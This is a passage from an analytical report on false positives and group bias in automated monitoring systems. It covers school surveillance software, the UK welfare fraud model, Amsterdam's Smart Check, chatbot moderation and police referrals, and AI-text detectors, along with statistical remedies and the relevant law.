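The Lawrence figures don't give a false positive rate because they leave out pupils who were never flagged. Figures from Vancouver, Washington, allow a rough estimate. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that nearly 2,200 pupils there, about 10% of the district's enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in a year. If two-thirds of them had done nothing of concern, as with the alerts in Lawrence, nearly 7% of all pupils were wrongly flagged that year.

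At the district's arts school, the software flagged about one pupil in four. One pupil had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. The software probably makes more false flags for pupils who write more fiction. If so, the type of writing affects its error rate, as it does for AI-text detectors.

Alert counts from different districts are hard to compare. Officers in Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, or about one a year for every 800 pupils. Vancouver's rate was roughly 80 times as high, so the Polk figure probably covers only alerts serious enough to reach the district's safety team.

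The Polk alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law on compulsory mental health evaluations. A hospitalisation shows that somebody took the alert seriously, but the child may not have been in danger, so these cases can't be counted as 72 correct flags.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on how the school responds. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans when friends teased her about her tan. Gaggle flagged the joke, and she was arrested that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, but Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

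None of these districts' figures compare alerts by race, disability or first language. The Knight Institute, an American free-speech organisation, cites a report that monitoring software has flagged or blocked content about race, which would affect some pupils more than others. It also says that no independent research supports the companies' claims to have saved thousands of lives. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that Lawrence, the only district with useful error figures, has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. Those figures don't apply to the new software.

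### How often is a fraud referral right?

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score these requests and refer the riskiest to an official, who approves or declines them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the model's fairness over the year to March 2025.

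The assessment doesn't give the number of referrals or the share that were right, but other published figures narrow both down:

- The model's referrals were 2.9 times as likely to prove fraudulent as requests in a random sample.
- Fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million paid in advances, or at most 7.5%.
- Officials rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged over three years, an average of 2,333 a year. This comes from a letter to MPs by DWP's most senior civil servant, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*.
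- The model scores about a million people a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by a privacy campaign group.

In the predictive-value formula, PPV = pT / ( pT + (1 − p)F ), the first of these figures, 2.9, is PPV divided by the base rate p, so PPV = 2.9p. DWP must have sampled the same fraction of high-risk requests as of low-risk ones, so that its random sample resembles all requests. DWP says the sample combines the two kinds "in equal proportions", but this can't mean half of each, because the high-risk half alone would then give the sample at least half the referrals' fraud rate, and the ratio of the two rates could not exceed 2.

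The table shows what follows for three possible base rates, assuming a million requests and 2,333 rejections a year.

| Requests that are fraudulent | Referrals that are right | Referrals a year | Honest claimants referred | False positive rate | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 22% | 10,700 | 8,400 | 0.9% | 3% |
| 4% | 12% | 20,100 | 17,800 | 1.9% | 6% |
| 2% | 6% | 40,200 | 37,900 | 3.9% | 12% |

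A base rate much below 2% is unlikely because, according to another part of the assessment, the model referred claimants aged 66 and over at 49 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44. Even if it referred everyone in the older group, it would have referred only about 2% of the younger one. Given the ratios for the other age groups, the model can't have referred more than about 4% of all requests, which is the figure in the last row.

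These estimates are rough because they combine figures from slightly different periods, and the share of requests that are fraudulent may differ from the share of money that is. Still, in every row at least three-quarters of the referrals are of honest people, and the model finds only a small part of the fraud. Schofield put the direct saving at less than £5 million over three years, but credited DWP's wider controls with preventing much more.

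A low predictive value is easier to defend here than in a school that calls the police, because the median delay was only one day when officials approved a referred request. Honest claimants are at greater risk if an official wrongly declines them. They don't get the advance unless they apply again successfully, and they appear as fraudsters in the figures above.

### Comparing hit rates between groups

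Auditors of fraud models don't have a set of people known to be innocent, so they often compare hit rates (positive predictive values) across groups. If flags are correct less often for one group, the model seems to be flagging that group on weaker evidence.

DWP publishes the ratios needed for this test. In the table, a 2 in the first column of numbers means the model referred the group twice as often as its comparison group.

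| Group | Compared with | Referral rate, ratio | Hit rate, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP compares two groups by the ratio of their referral rates and the ratio of the shares of their referrals that were right. It counts a result as good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below it, so it approves the results for couples, who have lower figures than single claimants on both measures. But the model referred couples only slightly less often than single claimants, while its referrals of couples were right only about a quarter as often. For example, if 12% of referrals of single claimants were right, about 3% of referrals of couples would be.

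DWP accepted that the results for older claimants and non-UK nationals needed attention and said it would retrain the model to reduce those disparities. It could not test for race or most other protected characteristics because too few referred claimants had answered the optional equality questions. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis, released under freedom of information rules, that also found disparities by age and nationality.

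The hit rates for UK and non-UK nationals were almost the same, and the difference was not statistically significant. But because the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, an honest non-UK national was a little over twice as likely to be referred. The IMA (2026), a citizens' rights watchdog, reports that DWP gave it evidence that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The gap can still arise without it, because other facts about a claimant can be closely linked to nationality.

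### Why equal hit rates can mislead

Even as a test of whether the model needs weaker evidence against one group, a comparison of hit rates can give the wrong answer. Suppose an auditor somehow knew the true risk of fraud for everyone in two invented groups:

| True risk of fraud | People in the reference group | People in the focal group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 100 | 50 |
| 80% | 100 | 300 |

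A monitor that flags everyone with a risk of 40% or more treats the groups alike. Its hit rate is 60% for the reference group (120 of 200) and 74% for the focal group (260 of 350). An auditor who compared these rates would conclude that the monitor was biased against the reference group.

Now suppose the monitor flags people in the reference group only if their risk is at least 40%, but flags people in the focal group at 10%. The focal group's hit rate falls to 60% (270 of 450), the same as the reference group's. The monitor discriminates, but the hit-rate test does not detect it.

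Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Bias concerns the people at the margin, whose risk is only just high enough for them to be flagged. The hit rate averages over everyone flagged, so it depends heavily on how many people are far above the margin.

This could affect the nationality result. DWP notes that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances. If gangs often invented foreign claimants, those near-certain frauds would raise the hit rate for non-UK nationals and could hide a weak case against many other non-UK claimants. DWP's figures can't show whether this happened.

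However, infra-marginality probably does not explain the result on couples. If couples made up a tenth of referrals, a referred couple's request was only about three-quarters as likely to be fraudulent as a request picked at random. A model that referred the riskiest few per cent of requests, using the same standard for everyone, would not have referred these couples. The actual model's scores probably overstate the risk for couples.

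Unfair decisions by officials can distort hit rates, just as unfair misconduct panels can distort the share of flags dismissed. The UK Department for Work and Pensions reduces one source of error by not telling officials the risk score or whether the model made the referral, but officials may still treat groups differently.

### Threshold tests

A threshold test is meant to estimate how high a person's risk must be before the monitor flags them. For each group, the auditor assumes that people's risks follow a curve of a certain shape and that the monitor flags everyone above some threshold. The flag rate is the share of the curve above the threshold, and the hit rate is the average risk of the people in that share. The auditor looks for the curve and threshold that best reproduce both rates. If the estimated threshold is lower for one group, the monitor flags members of that group on less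 evidence.

A flag rate and a hit rate alone don't determine the threshold, because a low threshold with a few very risky people can produce the same two rates as a higher threshold with many moderately risky ones. The method therefore needs data from many places, such as police districts or benefit offices, and an assumption about how the distribution of risk varies between them. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated thresholds may be wrong too.

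Researchers developed threshold tests for police searches, where nobody records how suspicious an officer found each driver. A monitor records a score for each person, so its auditor can often use the simpler method of comparing hit rates only among people who scored just above the cut-off. In the invented example, this would reveal the double standard, because people just above the cut-off have a 40% risk in one group and a 10% risk in the other.

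The simpler method needs many cases. DWP's model produces about 2,300 rejections a year across all groups, and only some of those requests had scores near the cut-off. The auditor also needs individual scores, but DWP publishes only ratios.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Journalists obtained better data from Amsterdam, which started work in 2021 on Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city gave MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* several versions of the algorithm, along with data on how it had scored real applicants, in response to a public records request.

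The City of Amsterdam describes a model that used 15 pieces of information about each application. It learned from historical data which applications were more likely to have "required further investigation", and an employee checked the ones it selected. The model could therefore have learned the biases of earlier staff, as abuse filters can learn the biases of annotators.

The first version of Amsterdam's AI welfare system was biased against migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The city reweighted the training data to correct this, but in the live pilot the system was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. The Rainforest Journalism Fund also reports a bias against women in the pilot, and says the remaining biases led the city to scrap the system.

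Correcting one disparity can create another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model wrongly flags 12% of migrant men, 8% of migrant women, 8% of Dutch men and 4% of Dutch women, and the four groups are equally large. Migrants and men each have an average rate of 10%, compared with 6% for Dutch people and for women. Retraining changes the rates to 7% for men and 9% for women, whatever their nationality. The gap between migrants and Dutch people has disappeared, but women are now wrongly flagged more often than men, which an audit of nationality alone would miss.

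The reversal in Amsterdam may have had other causes. The pilot's applicants may have differed from the people in the historical data, and because the pilot was short, the gap may be based on few cases. Whatever the cause, the city found the problem only because it tested the revised model on live applications and checked more than one characteristic.

### AI companies and their users

Companies that run chatbots also screen what people type. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag conversations and trained staff then read them in context. Staff may dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. The company tells the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

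The choice of threshold became a public issue after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had detected the suspect's account in June 2025. NDTV reports that the company banned the account but did not tell the police because it had not identified credible or imminent planning. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said it later discovered that the attacker had used a second account.

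By April 2026, OpenAI was describing its criteria for reporting users to the police as flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. A looser standard should miss fewer attackers, but it will also send the police to more people who were venting or writing fiction.

OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown of the figure, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) adds that there was no baseline to compare it with. Regular reports should begin in early 2027. To work out how often referrals are right, an auditor would need to know what the police found in each case.

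Reported cases can't show how often monitors flag harmless people, because referrals that lead to a charge are much more likely to reach the news than those that end when an officer finds a harmless explanation. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling the chatbot Claude about violent ideas.

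Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes more about account bans. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the previous six months it had banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, according to figures quoted by the campaign group No AI Lockout. The share of successful appeals rose from 3.3% to 10.6%.

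If each successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least 0.4% of the bans in early 2026 were wrong. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, the figure would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true share is probably in between, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but some innocent users give up without appealing. Neither figure is a false positive rate, which is the share of innocent users who were banned, because Anthropic doesn't say how many innocent users it has.

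The growth in bans may not reflect growing misuse either. In August 2025, Anthropic described enforcement against violations of its usage policy, but the 2026 page also covers its terms of service and its supported regions policy, under which users can lose access because of where they are. Such a rule affects people in some countries far more than others, however accurately the company applies it.

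### Do the companies publish error rates by language?

Anthropic doesn't break down its totals for bans and appeals by language, country or any other characteristic of the user. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists government data requests and reports of child abuse material, but not bans, police referrals or error rates. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains how to appeal but doesn't give the number of appeals.

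The closest thing to an error rate is in OpenAI's report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act. It says that the company's new moderation model scored 42% better than the previous version on a measure combining precision and recall, and that the improvement was consistent across 98% of the languages tested. The new model scored higher in ten languages, including English, than the previous one had in English.

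Users can't tell from a 42% improvement how often the model is wrong in any language. The improvement could take a score from 0.4 to 0.57 or from 0.6 to 0.85. If one language started at 0.4 and another at 0.6, the gap between them would grow. The figure describes the technology OpenAI uses for custom chatbots and shared content, not the staff decisions that lead to a ban or a police referral.

EU rules may produce better evidence. Maynard's guide to the standard reporting templates says they include accuracy, precision and recall for each service and language. OpenAI and Anthropic publish these templates as separate data files. The accompanying texts, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), contain no error rates, and Anthropic's report covers only some features of its chatbot. The European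 Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so it must undergo annual independent audits, according to Pinsent Masons.

Figures by language would help a lot, because error rates varied widely between languages in the tests by Sabadin and colleagues. But they would not show whether a filter performs worse for people writing English as a second language, or for speakers of a particular dialect, than for other people writing in English.

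### Random checks of people who were not flagged

The most direct solution to these problems is to investigate some people at random. A welfare agency can do this more easily than a university, because checking documents is already part of its work. The checks reveal the base rate p in each group. If r is the share of a group that the monitor flags and h is the group's hit rate, its false positive rate is

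F = r(1 − h) / (1 − p).

Suppose a fraud model flags 4% of requests from one group and 2% from another, and the hit rate, the share of flagged requests that are fraudulent, is 12% in both. Random checks show that 5% of all requests from the first group and 2.5% from the second are fraudulent. The false positive rates are then 3.7% and 1.8%, so honest members of the first group are about twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, even though the hit rates are equal.

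DWP already mixes a random sample of requests that its model rated low-risk into the referrals it sends to officials. But Schofield told MPs that the department has no formal random enquiry programme to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. If DWP published the fraud rate in its existing sample as well as the 2.9 ratio, anyone could calculate how often a referral is right without the guesswork above. Calculating this for each group would take a larger sample. An auditor needs about 1,100 random checks in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% fraud rate from a 4% one.

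Checking a random sample of unflagged people fails when very few people are guilty. If one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, staff who read the conversations of 3,000 unflagged users will almost certainly find no attackers. By the rule of three, they could then conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than one unflagged user in 1,000 is dangerous, which could still mean nearly 10,000 dangerous users among 10 million. Random reading also invades the privacy of people who have given no cause for suspicion.

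Schools and AI companies could still use a smaller version of DWP's method to test their reviewers. They could mix harmless, unflagged messages into the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are, and count how often reviewers see a threat in them. If reviewers escalated harmless messages in one dialect or language more often than in others, they would be adding to the monitor's errors, and auditors could not treat their verdicts as ground truth.

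## Attempts to equalise the errors

A developer whose detector wrongly flags one group more often than others can retrain it. An institution that only buys the detector can't retrain it, but it can change the threshold, ignore some of the scores, or use other detectors or people to check the flags.

### Retraining on wrongly flagged texts

Park and colleagues suggest that a classifier can learn to treat features of non-native writing as signs of AI. The obvious remedy is to train it on more human writing of that kind. After Emi and Spero retrained Pangram on human texts it had wrongly flagged, false positives nearly disappeared on second-language texts. False positives also fell on emails, which they had held out of the training set, so the improvement extended beyond the kinds of text used in training. However, emails are a weak test of whether it would extend to an unfamiliar dialect.

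A developer can only find wrongly flagged texts in the collections it searches. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that an openly available Pangram model wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from the study's control period and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

There is little training text for some groups. Basu and colleagues found that Desklib wrongly flagged 35% of essays by Native American pupils and 14% of those by White pupils. The three public collections that Stowe and colleagues combined contain very few essays by Native American pupils. Developers could train on the dialect texts in Basu and colleagues' collection, but they would then need other texts for testing.

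Retraining may also make a detector miss more AI text written in a learner's style. To measure this, a developer has to test the detector on such text before and after retraining.

### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose a detector's scores for honest essays follow bell curves of equal width, and L2 writers' scores average half a standard deviation higher than native speakers'. AI essays average 3.6 standard deviations above honest native ones, whoever submits them. A shared threshold that flags 1% of native speakers' honest essays then flags 3.4% of L2 writers' honest essays. The table shows what happens to 10,000 essays from L2 writers, 1,000 of them AI-written, if the university raises the threshold for that group until it flags only 1% of their honest essays.

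| | Shared threshold | Higher threshold for L2 writers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest essays flagged | 305 | 90 |
| AI essays caught | 899 | 780 |
| AI essays missed | 101 | 220 |
| Flags that are right | 75% | 90% |

With the change, the detector wrongly flags 215 fewer honest essays but misses 119 more AI-written ones. Honest writers in both groups now face the same risk of being flagged, but the detector misses 22% of AI essays from L2 writers and 10% of those from native speakers. A native speaker who uses AI would therefore be less likely to be caught if they registered as an L2 writer.

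The university could also close the gap by lowering the threshold for native speakers until the detector wrongly flagged 3.4% of their essays too. The detector would then catch 96% of their AI-written essays, but it would still wrongly flag L2 writers as often as before. An audit should therefore report each group's false-positive rate as well as the gap.

A stricter threshold can reduce detection of AI text much more when the detector is weaker. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested Binoculars at two settings on 150 human-written and 150 AI-written articles. The looser setting caught 100 of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2 human ones. The stricter setting flagged no human articles but caught only 60 of the AI ones.

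### Sixty groups defined by the text

*Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes Panizo and colleagues, 2025) sets thresholds by features of the text instead of the writer's identity. It groups texts by length (three categories), personality type (five, which a language model inferred from the writing), style (formal or informal) and sentiment (positive or negative). None of the resulting 60 groups is defined by first language, race or disability. An operator can apply such thresholds without knowing anything about the writer, but the study doesn't show whether they help L2 writers.

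For each of five fairness measures, the researchers took the gap between the highest and lowest group. Their stated objective was to make the largest of these gaps as small as possible:

minimise, over all thresholds, max over k of ( highest group value of measure k − lowest group value of measure k ).

The algorithm, FairOPT, works towards this indirectly, because the size of the gaps between groups doesn't affect which way it moves a threshold. It typically starts every group's threshold at 0.5, tries slightly higher and lower values, and moves in whichever direction improves that group's accuracy, with a penalty if a combined measure of precision and recall falls too low. After each round it checks whether the gaps are below a limit, such as 20 percentage points, and stops if they are and accuracy is acceptable.

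They trained the thresholds on 19,117 texts and tested them on 4,779, half human and half AI-written. The table gives averages over nine detectors.

| Gap between highest and lowest group, in percentage points | Threshold of 0.5 | FairOPT |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 94.7 | 43.1 |
| Flag rate | 97.3 | 67.7 |
| Positive predictive value | 91.3 | 73.3 |
| Average of false positive and false negative rates | 75.1 | 58.5 |
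| Equalised odds | 85.0 | 63.8 |
| Mean of the five | 88.7 | 61.3 |

The "27.4%" reduction in the paper's abstract is a fall of 27.4 percentage points in the mean. Equalised odds is supposed to be the larger of the gaps in false positive and true positive rates, so it can't be smaller than the false positive gap. At the threshold of 0.5, the reported equalised odds is smaller than the false positive gap, so at least one of those two figures is wrong or follows a different definition.

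Accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 63.4%, which makes the remedy look almost free. But when half the texts are human-written, accuracy is 1 minus the average of the false positive and false negative rates. If FairOPT lowered the overall false positive rate by 20 percentage points, it must have raised the share of AI text missed by almost 21. (Another table in the paper puts accuracy at around 90%, without explaining the difference.)

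The thresholds suggest that this is roughly what happened. For one detector, RoBERTa-large, Jung and colleagues list the thresholds from a simpler version of FairOPT, with 15 groups based only on length and personality. All 15 rose from 0.5 to between 0.970 and 0.998. Raising everyone's threshold that far would probably narrow the gap in false positive rates even without separate thresholds, because a detector that rarely flags anything can't flag one group much more than another. The researchers compared FairOPT with shared thresholds of 0.5 and 0.287. A comparison with a shared threshold of about 0.98 would have shown how much the grouping contributed.

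Chance may also explain much of the gap that remained after FairOPT. The paper reports gaps separately for three collections of text. If the groups and collections were equal in size, each group had about 13 human-written test texts per collection. Even if every group had the same underlying false positive rate of 20%, the highest and lowest measured rates among 60 groups of that size would differ by about 48 percentage points on average, more than the 43 points that remained.

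### Withholding a verdict

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes that most detectors already recommend a minimum length. Refusing to score shorter texts can reduce the gap in error rates between groups if one group writes less. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 4% of honest essays under 300 words and 0.5% of longer ones, and that 40% of L2 essays and 15% of native essays are short. It wrongly flags 1.9% of L2 essays and 1.0% of native ones. If it doesn't score short essays, the rates across all essays fall to 0.3% and 0.4%.

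The university then has no check on 40% of L2 essays. If teachers judge those by eye and wrongly suspect 5% of the honest ones, the total false-positive rates rise to 2.3% for L2 writers and 1.2% for native speakers, both higher than before. The 5% figure may be too low, since the admissions staff whom Isley and colleagues tested did far worse. The remedy works only if staff do not treat "no verdict" as evidence for or against the student.

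A detector can also withhold a verdict when its score is uncertain. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) suggests conformal prediction, which uses texts of known origin to calibrate when a detector should answer "human", "AI" or "could be either". In the usual version, the detector's answer includes the true one at least, say, 99% of the time. This guarantee is an average over all texts like those used for calibration, so it can hide a much higher error rate for L2 writers, just as a cap on the overall false positive rate can. Calibrating separately for each group would fix this, but the university would have to know each writer's group.

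### Requiring two detectors to agree

If two detectors each wrongly flag a share F of honest essays, and the correlation between their wrong flags is ρ, the share that both flag is

F² + ρF(1 − F).

Flagging an essay only when two detectors agree reduces false positives. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same essay in only 1 case in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 31 in 10,000. Requiring agreement also lets more AI text through. If each detector catches 90% of AI text and their misses are independent, only 81% will be caught by both.

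Requiring two detectors to agree before flagging an essay can lower the error rate for both groups but widen the relative gap between them. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 5% of essays by second-language (L2) writers and 1% of essays by native speakers, and the correlation between the detectors' errors is 0.5 for L2 essays and 0.1 for native ones. This rule would wrongly flag 2.6% of the L2 essays and 0.11% of the native ones, making L2 writers 24 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, up from five times. In the TOEFL study, requiring all seven detectors to agree would still have left a false positive rate of 20%.

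Stowe and colleagues compared 16 systems and found that scores correlated above 0.6 in only 5.5% of pairs, and above 0.8 in none. This offers limited reassurance, because much weaker correlations can cause trouble and several of the systems were no better than guessing. An institution would need to know how often two good detectors wrongly flag the same L2 essays at strict thresholds.

A weighted combination of detectors is less drastic than a veto. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* reports that one such combination lowered false positives on academic writing. The paper's student essays had no demographic labels, so the researchers could not check whether every group benefited.

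### How well do people recognise AI text?

Russell and colleagues hired nine native English speakers to judge articles from American newspapers and magazines, each paired with an AI article on the same topic. Four did not use chatbots for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch of 60 and mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI, while reporting high confidence. The other five often used chatbots for writing tasks. On the same batch, they caught 93% of the AI articles on average and mistook 3% of the human ones for AI.

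A suspicion from one of the frequent users multiplies the odds that an article is AI-written by about 28, compared with 1.1 for a suspicion from one of the others. Asking one of the others to confirm a detector's flag therefore adds almost no evidence.

The five frequent users then judged 300 articles, including some that a model had paraphrased or written to evade detection. Their majority vote missed one AI article and made no other errors. Individually they were less reliable. One wrongly suspected 30% of the human articles in one batch, and another caught none of the AI articles in the hardest batch. The vote worked because they seldom made the same mistakes. At $2 a judgement, five opinions cost $10 an article, which is affordable for flagged essays but expensive for a whole university's coursework.

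The three annotators in the study by Stowe and colleagues did no better than chance, whereas Russell and colleagues' five frequent users together judged every article in the Claude batch correctly. Both studies used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the AI model doesn't explain the difference. The tasks were different. Stowe and colleagues had the model continue a pupil's essay from its first twenty tokens, so it could imitate a pupil's style, while Russell and colleagues had it write a whole magazine-style article from a title. Experience probably matters too. Stowe and colleagues call their annotators experts, but expertise in language doesn't necessarily mean long practice with chatbots. Russell and colleagues' non-users were near chance on articles that the frequent users found easy.

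Some people can recognise some AI text very well, but an institution can't assume that its staff are among them. It can test them on essays of known origin, including essays by L2 writers. Russell and colleagues studied professional journalism, and even there the absence of errors on 150 human articles rules out only false positive rates above about 2%. The frequent chatbot users in their study looked for overused words such as "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions, all of which an honest student might learn in an essay-writing course. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than chatbots do, which could protect some L2 writers. The study tested models from 2024, and newer models may write differently.

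### Do reviewers defer to the score?

A second review is much less useful if the reviewer has already seen the detector's verdict. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, and a reviewer with a 4% false positive rate checks the flags independently. Only 0.04% of honest essays are both flagged and confirmed. If the reviewer instead accepts the detector's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, the figure rises to 0.52%, 13 times as high. Even a reviewer who never sees the verdict may be misled by the same plain wording that triggered the flag.

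Some indirect evidence suggests that labels sway readers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which the label on a passage affected readers' preferences more than the text did. Readers preferred machine-written passages labelled "human" 68.4% of the time. Because they were choosing the passage they liked better, not deciding whether somebody had cheated, the experiment can't show how often a misconduct panel defers to a detector.

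A university could measure how detector scores affect panels' verdicts for each group by giving panels the same essays with high, low or no scores attached. In real cases, reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the score. Mixing in unflagged essays would also stop them from assuming that every essay they review is suspect.

### What the law allows

In the United States, employers may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). First language is not on the list, but a threshold that depended on it might closely track national origin. A court would also have to decide whether a detector run on job applications counts as an employment-related test. The provision doesn't cover university misconduct cases, and it doesn't mention thresholds based on a text's length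 or style, such as those in FairOPT.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, is also withdrawing older guidance on how employers can justify a selection method that disadvantages a group. National Law Review reports that the agency projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the proposal went to the White House for review. Withdrawing the guidance would not lift the ban on group-specific cut-offs, because the ban is in the statute.

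The EU's AI Act classes systems that monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests as high-risk, which brings duties that include checking training data for bias. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists education and employment among the areas affected. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by the new date will have to comply only if they are substantially modified afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Existing proctoring software could therefore stay outside the rules for years. The Act's wording on tests clearly fits exam proctoring, but whether it covers a detector that a university runs on coursework is less clear.

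The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also makes it easier to test for bias. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, and the new Article 4a extends this to organisations that use AI systems and to developers of systems that are not high-risk. They may use the data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article doesn't require anyone to test for bias.

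These safeguards could make repeated audits awkward. A university that deletes its data after correcting one version of a detector may have to collect it again when the company releases a new one. The ban on sharing could also keep outside auditors from seeing individual records, in which case the university would have to run the comparison itself. If the threshold depended on a student's ethnicity, the university would need that information for every essay, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete it.

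### When nobody knows the writer's group

Many institutions have no record of a writer's first language, and the operators of a website that checks pasted text don't know who wrote it. Some training methods need group labels during development but not when the model is in use. Jung, Lee and colleagues propose one in *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes*. It is meant to protect groups on which a model performs badly, and it allows for some groups' data changing more than others'. It is a general machine-learning method, not a tested remedy for AI-text detectors, and an auditor would still need to know the writers' groups to check whether it had worked.

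Official data on groups is also becoming scarcer in the United States. Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, describe a July 2026 plan to stop requiring employers, public school systems and colleges to report demographic data on their staff, not their students. Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted on 8 December to drop the requirement for companies. Employers can still collect the data, but those that stop will find it harder to check whether their monitors wrongly flag some groups of employees more than others.

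Auditors who lack direct records of group membership use proxies such as nationality. Suppose a university has 2,000 honest L2 writers and 8,000 honest native speakers who each submit one essay, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the L2 writers and 1% of the native speakers. International students make up 1,200 of the L2 writers and 800 of the native speakers.

| | L2 writers | Native speakers | Wrong flags | False positive rate |
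|---|---|---|---|---|
| International students | 1,200 | 800 | 68 | 3.4% |
| Domestic students | 800 | 7,200 | 112 | 1.4% |

The proxy halves the gap, from 4 percentage points to 2. If the detector's error rate depends only on first language, the measured gap is

true gap × (share of L2 writers among international students − share among domestic students),

which here is 4 × (0.6 − 0.1). The university could survey a random sample of students about their first language, estimate the two shares, and divide the measured gap by the difference between them. The estimate becomes unstable when the shares are close together.

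A proxy is less suitable for setting thresholds. If the university raised the threshold for international students, 800 domestic L2 writers would still face the 5% rate, while 800 international native speakers would get leniency they did not need.

Auditors who use software to guess a writer's first language from the text can overestimate the gap in false-positive rates between first-language and second-language (L2) writers. Suppose half of L2 essays use plain wording and half are fluent, and the detector wrongly flags 8% of the plain ones and 2% of the fluent ones. If the software recognises only the plain essays as L2 writing, the auditor will measure a false-positive rate of 8% for L2 writers instead of the true 5%. A university that used the same guess to set each writer's threshold would give fluent L2 writers no protection.

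Groups can also be too broad to protect an individual. Garland notes that a detector has no information about how the student who submitted a text usually writes. Even with an accurate record of first language, a threshold suited to the average L2 writer may be far too strict for one whose ordinary prose resembles a chatbot's. Earlier supervised work by the same student would be better evidence of how that student writes than group membership.
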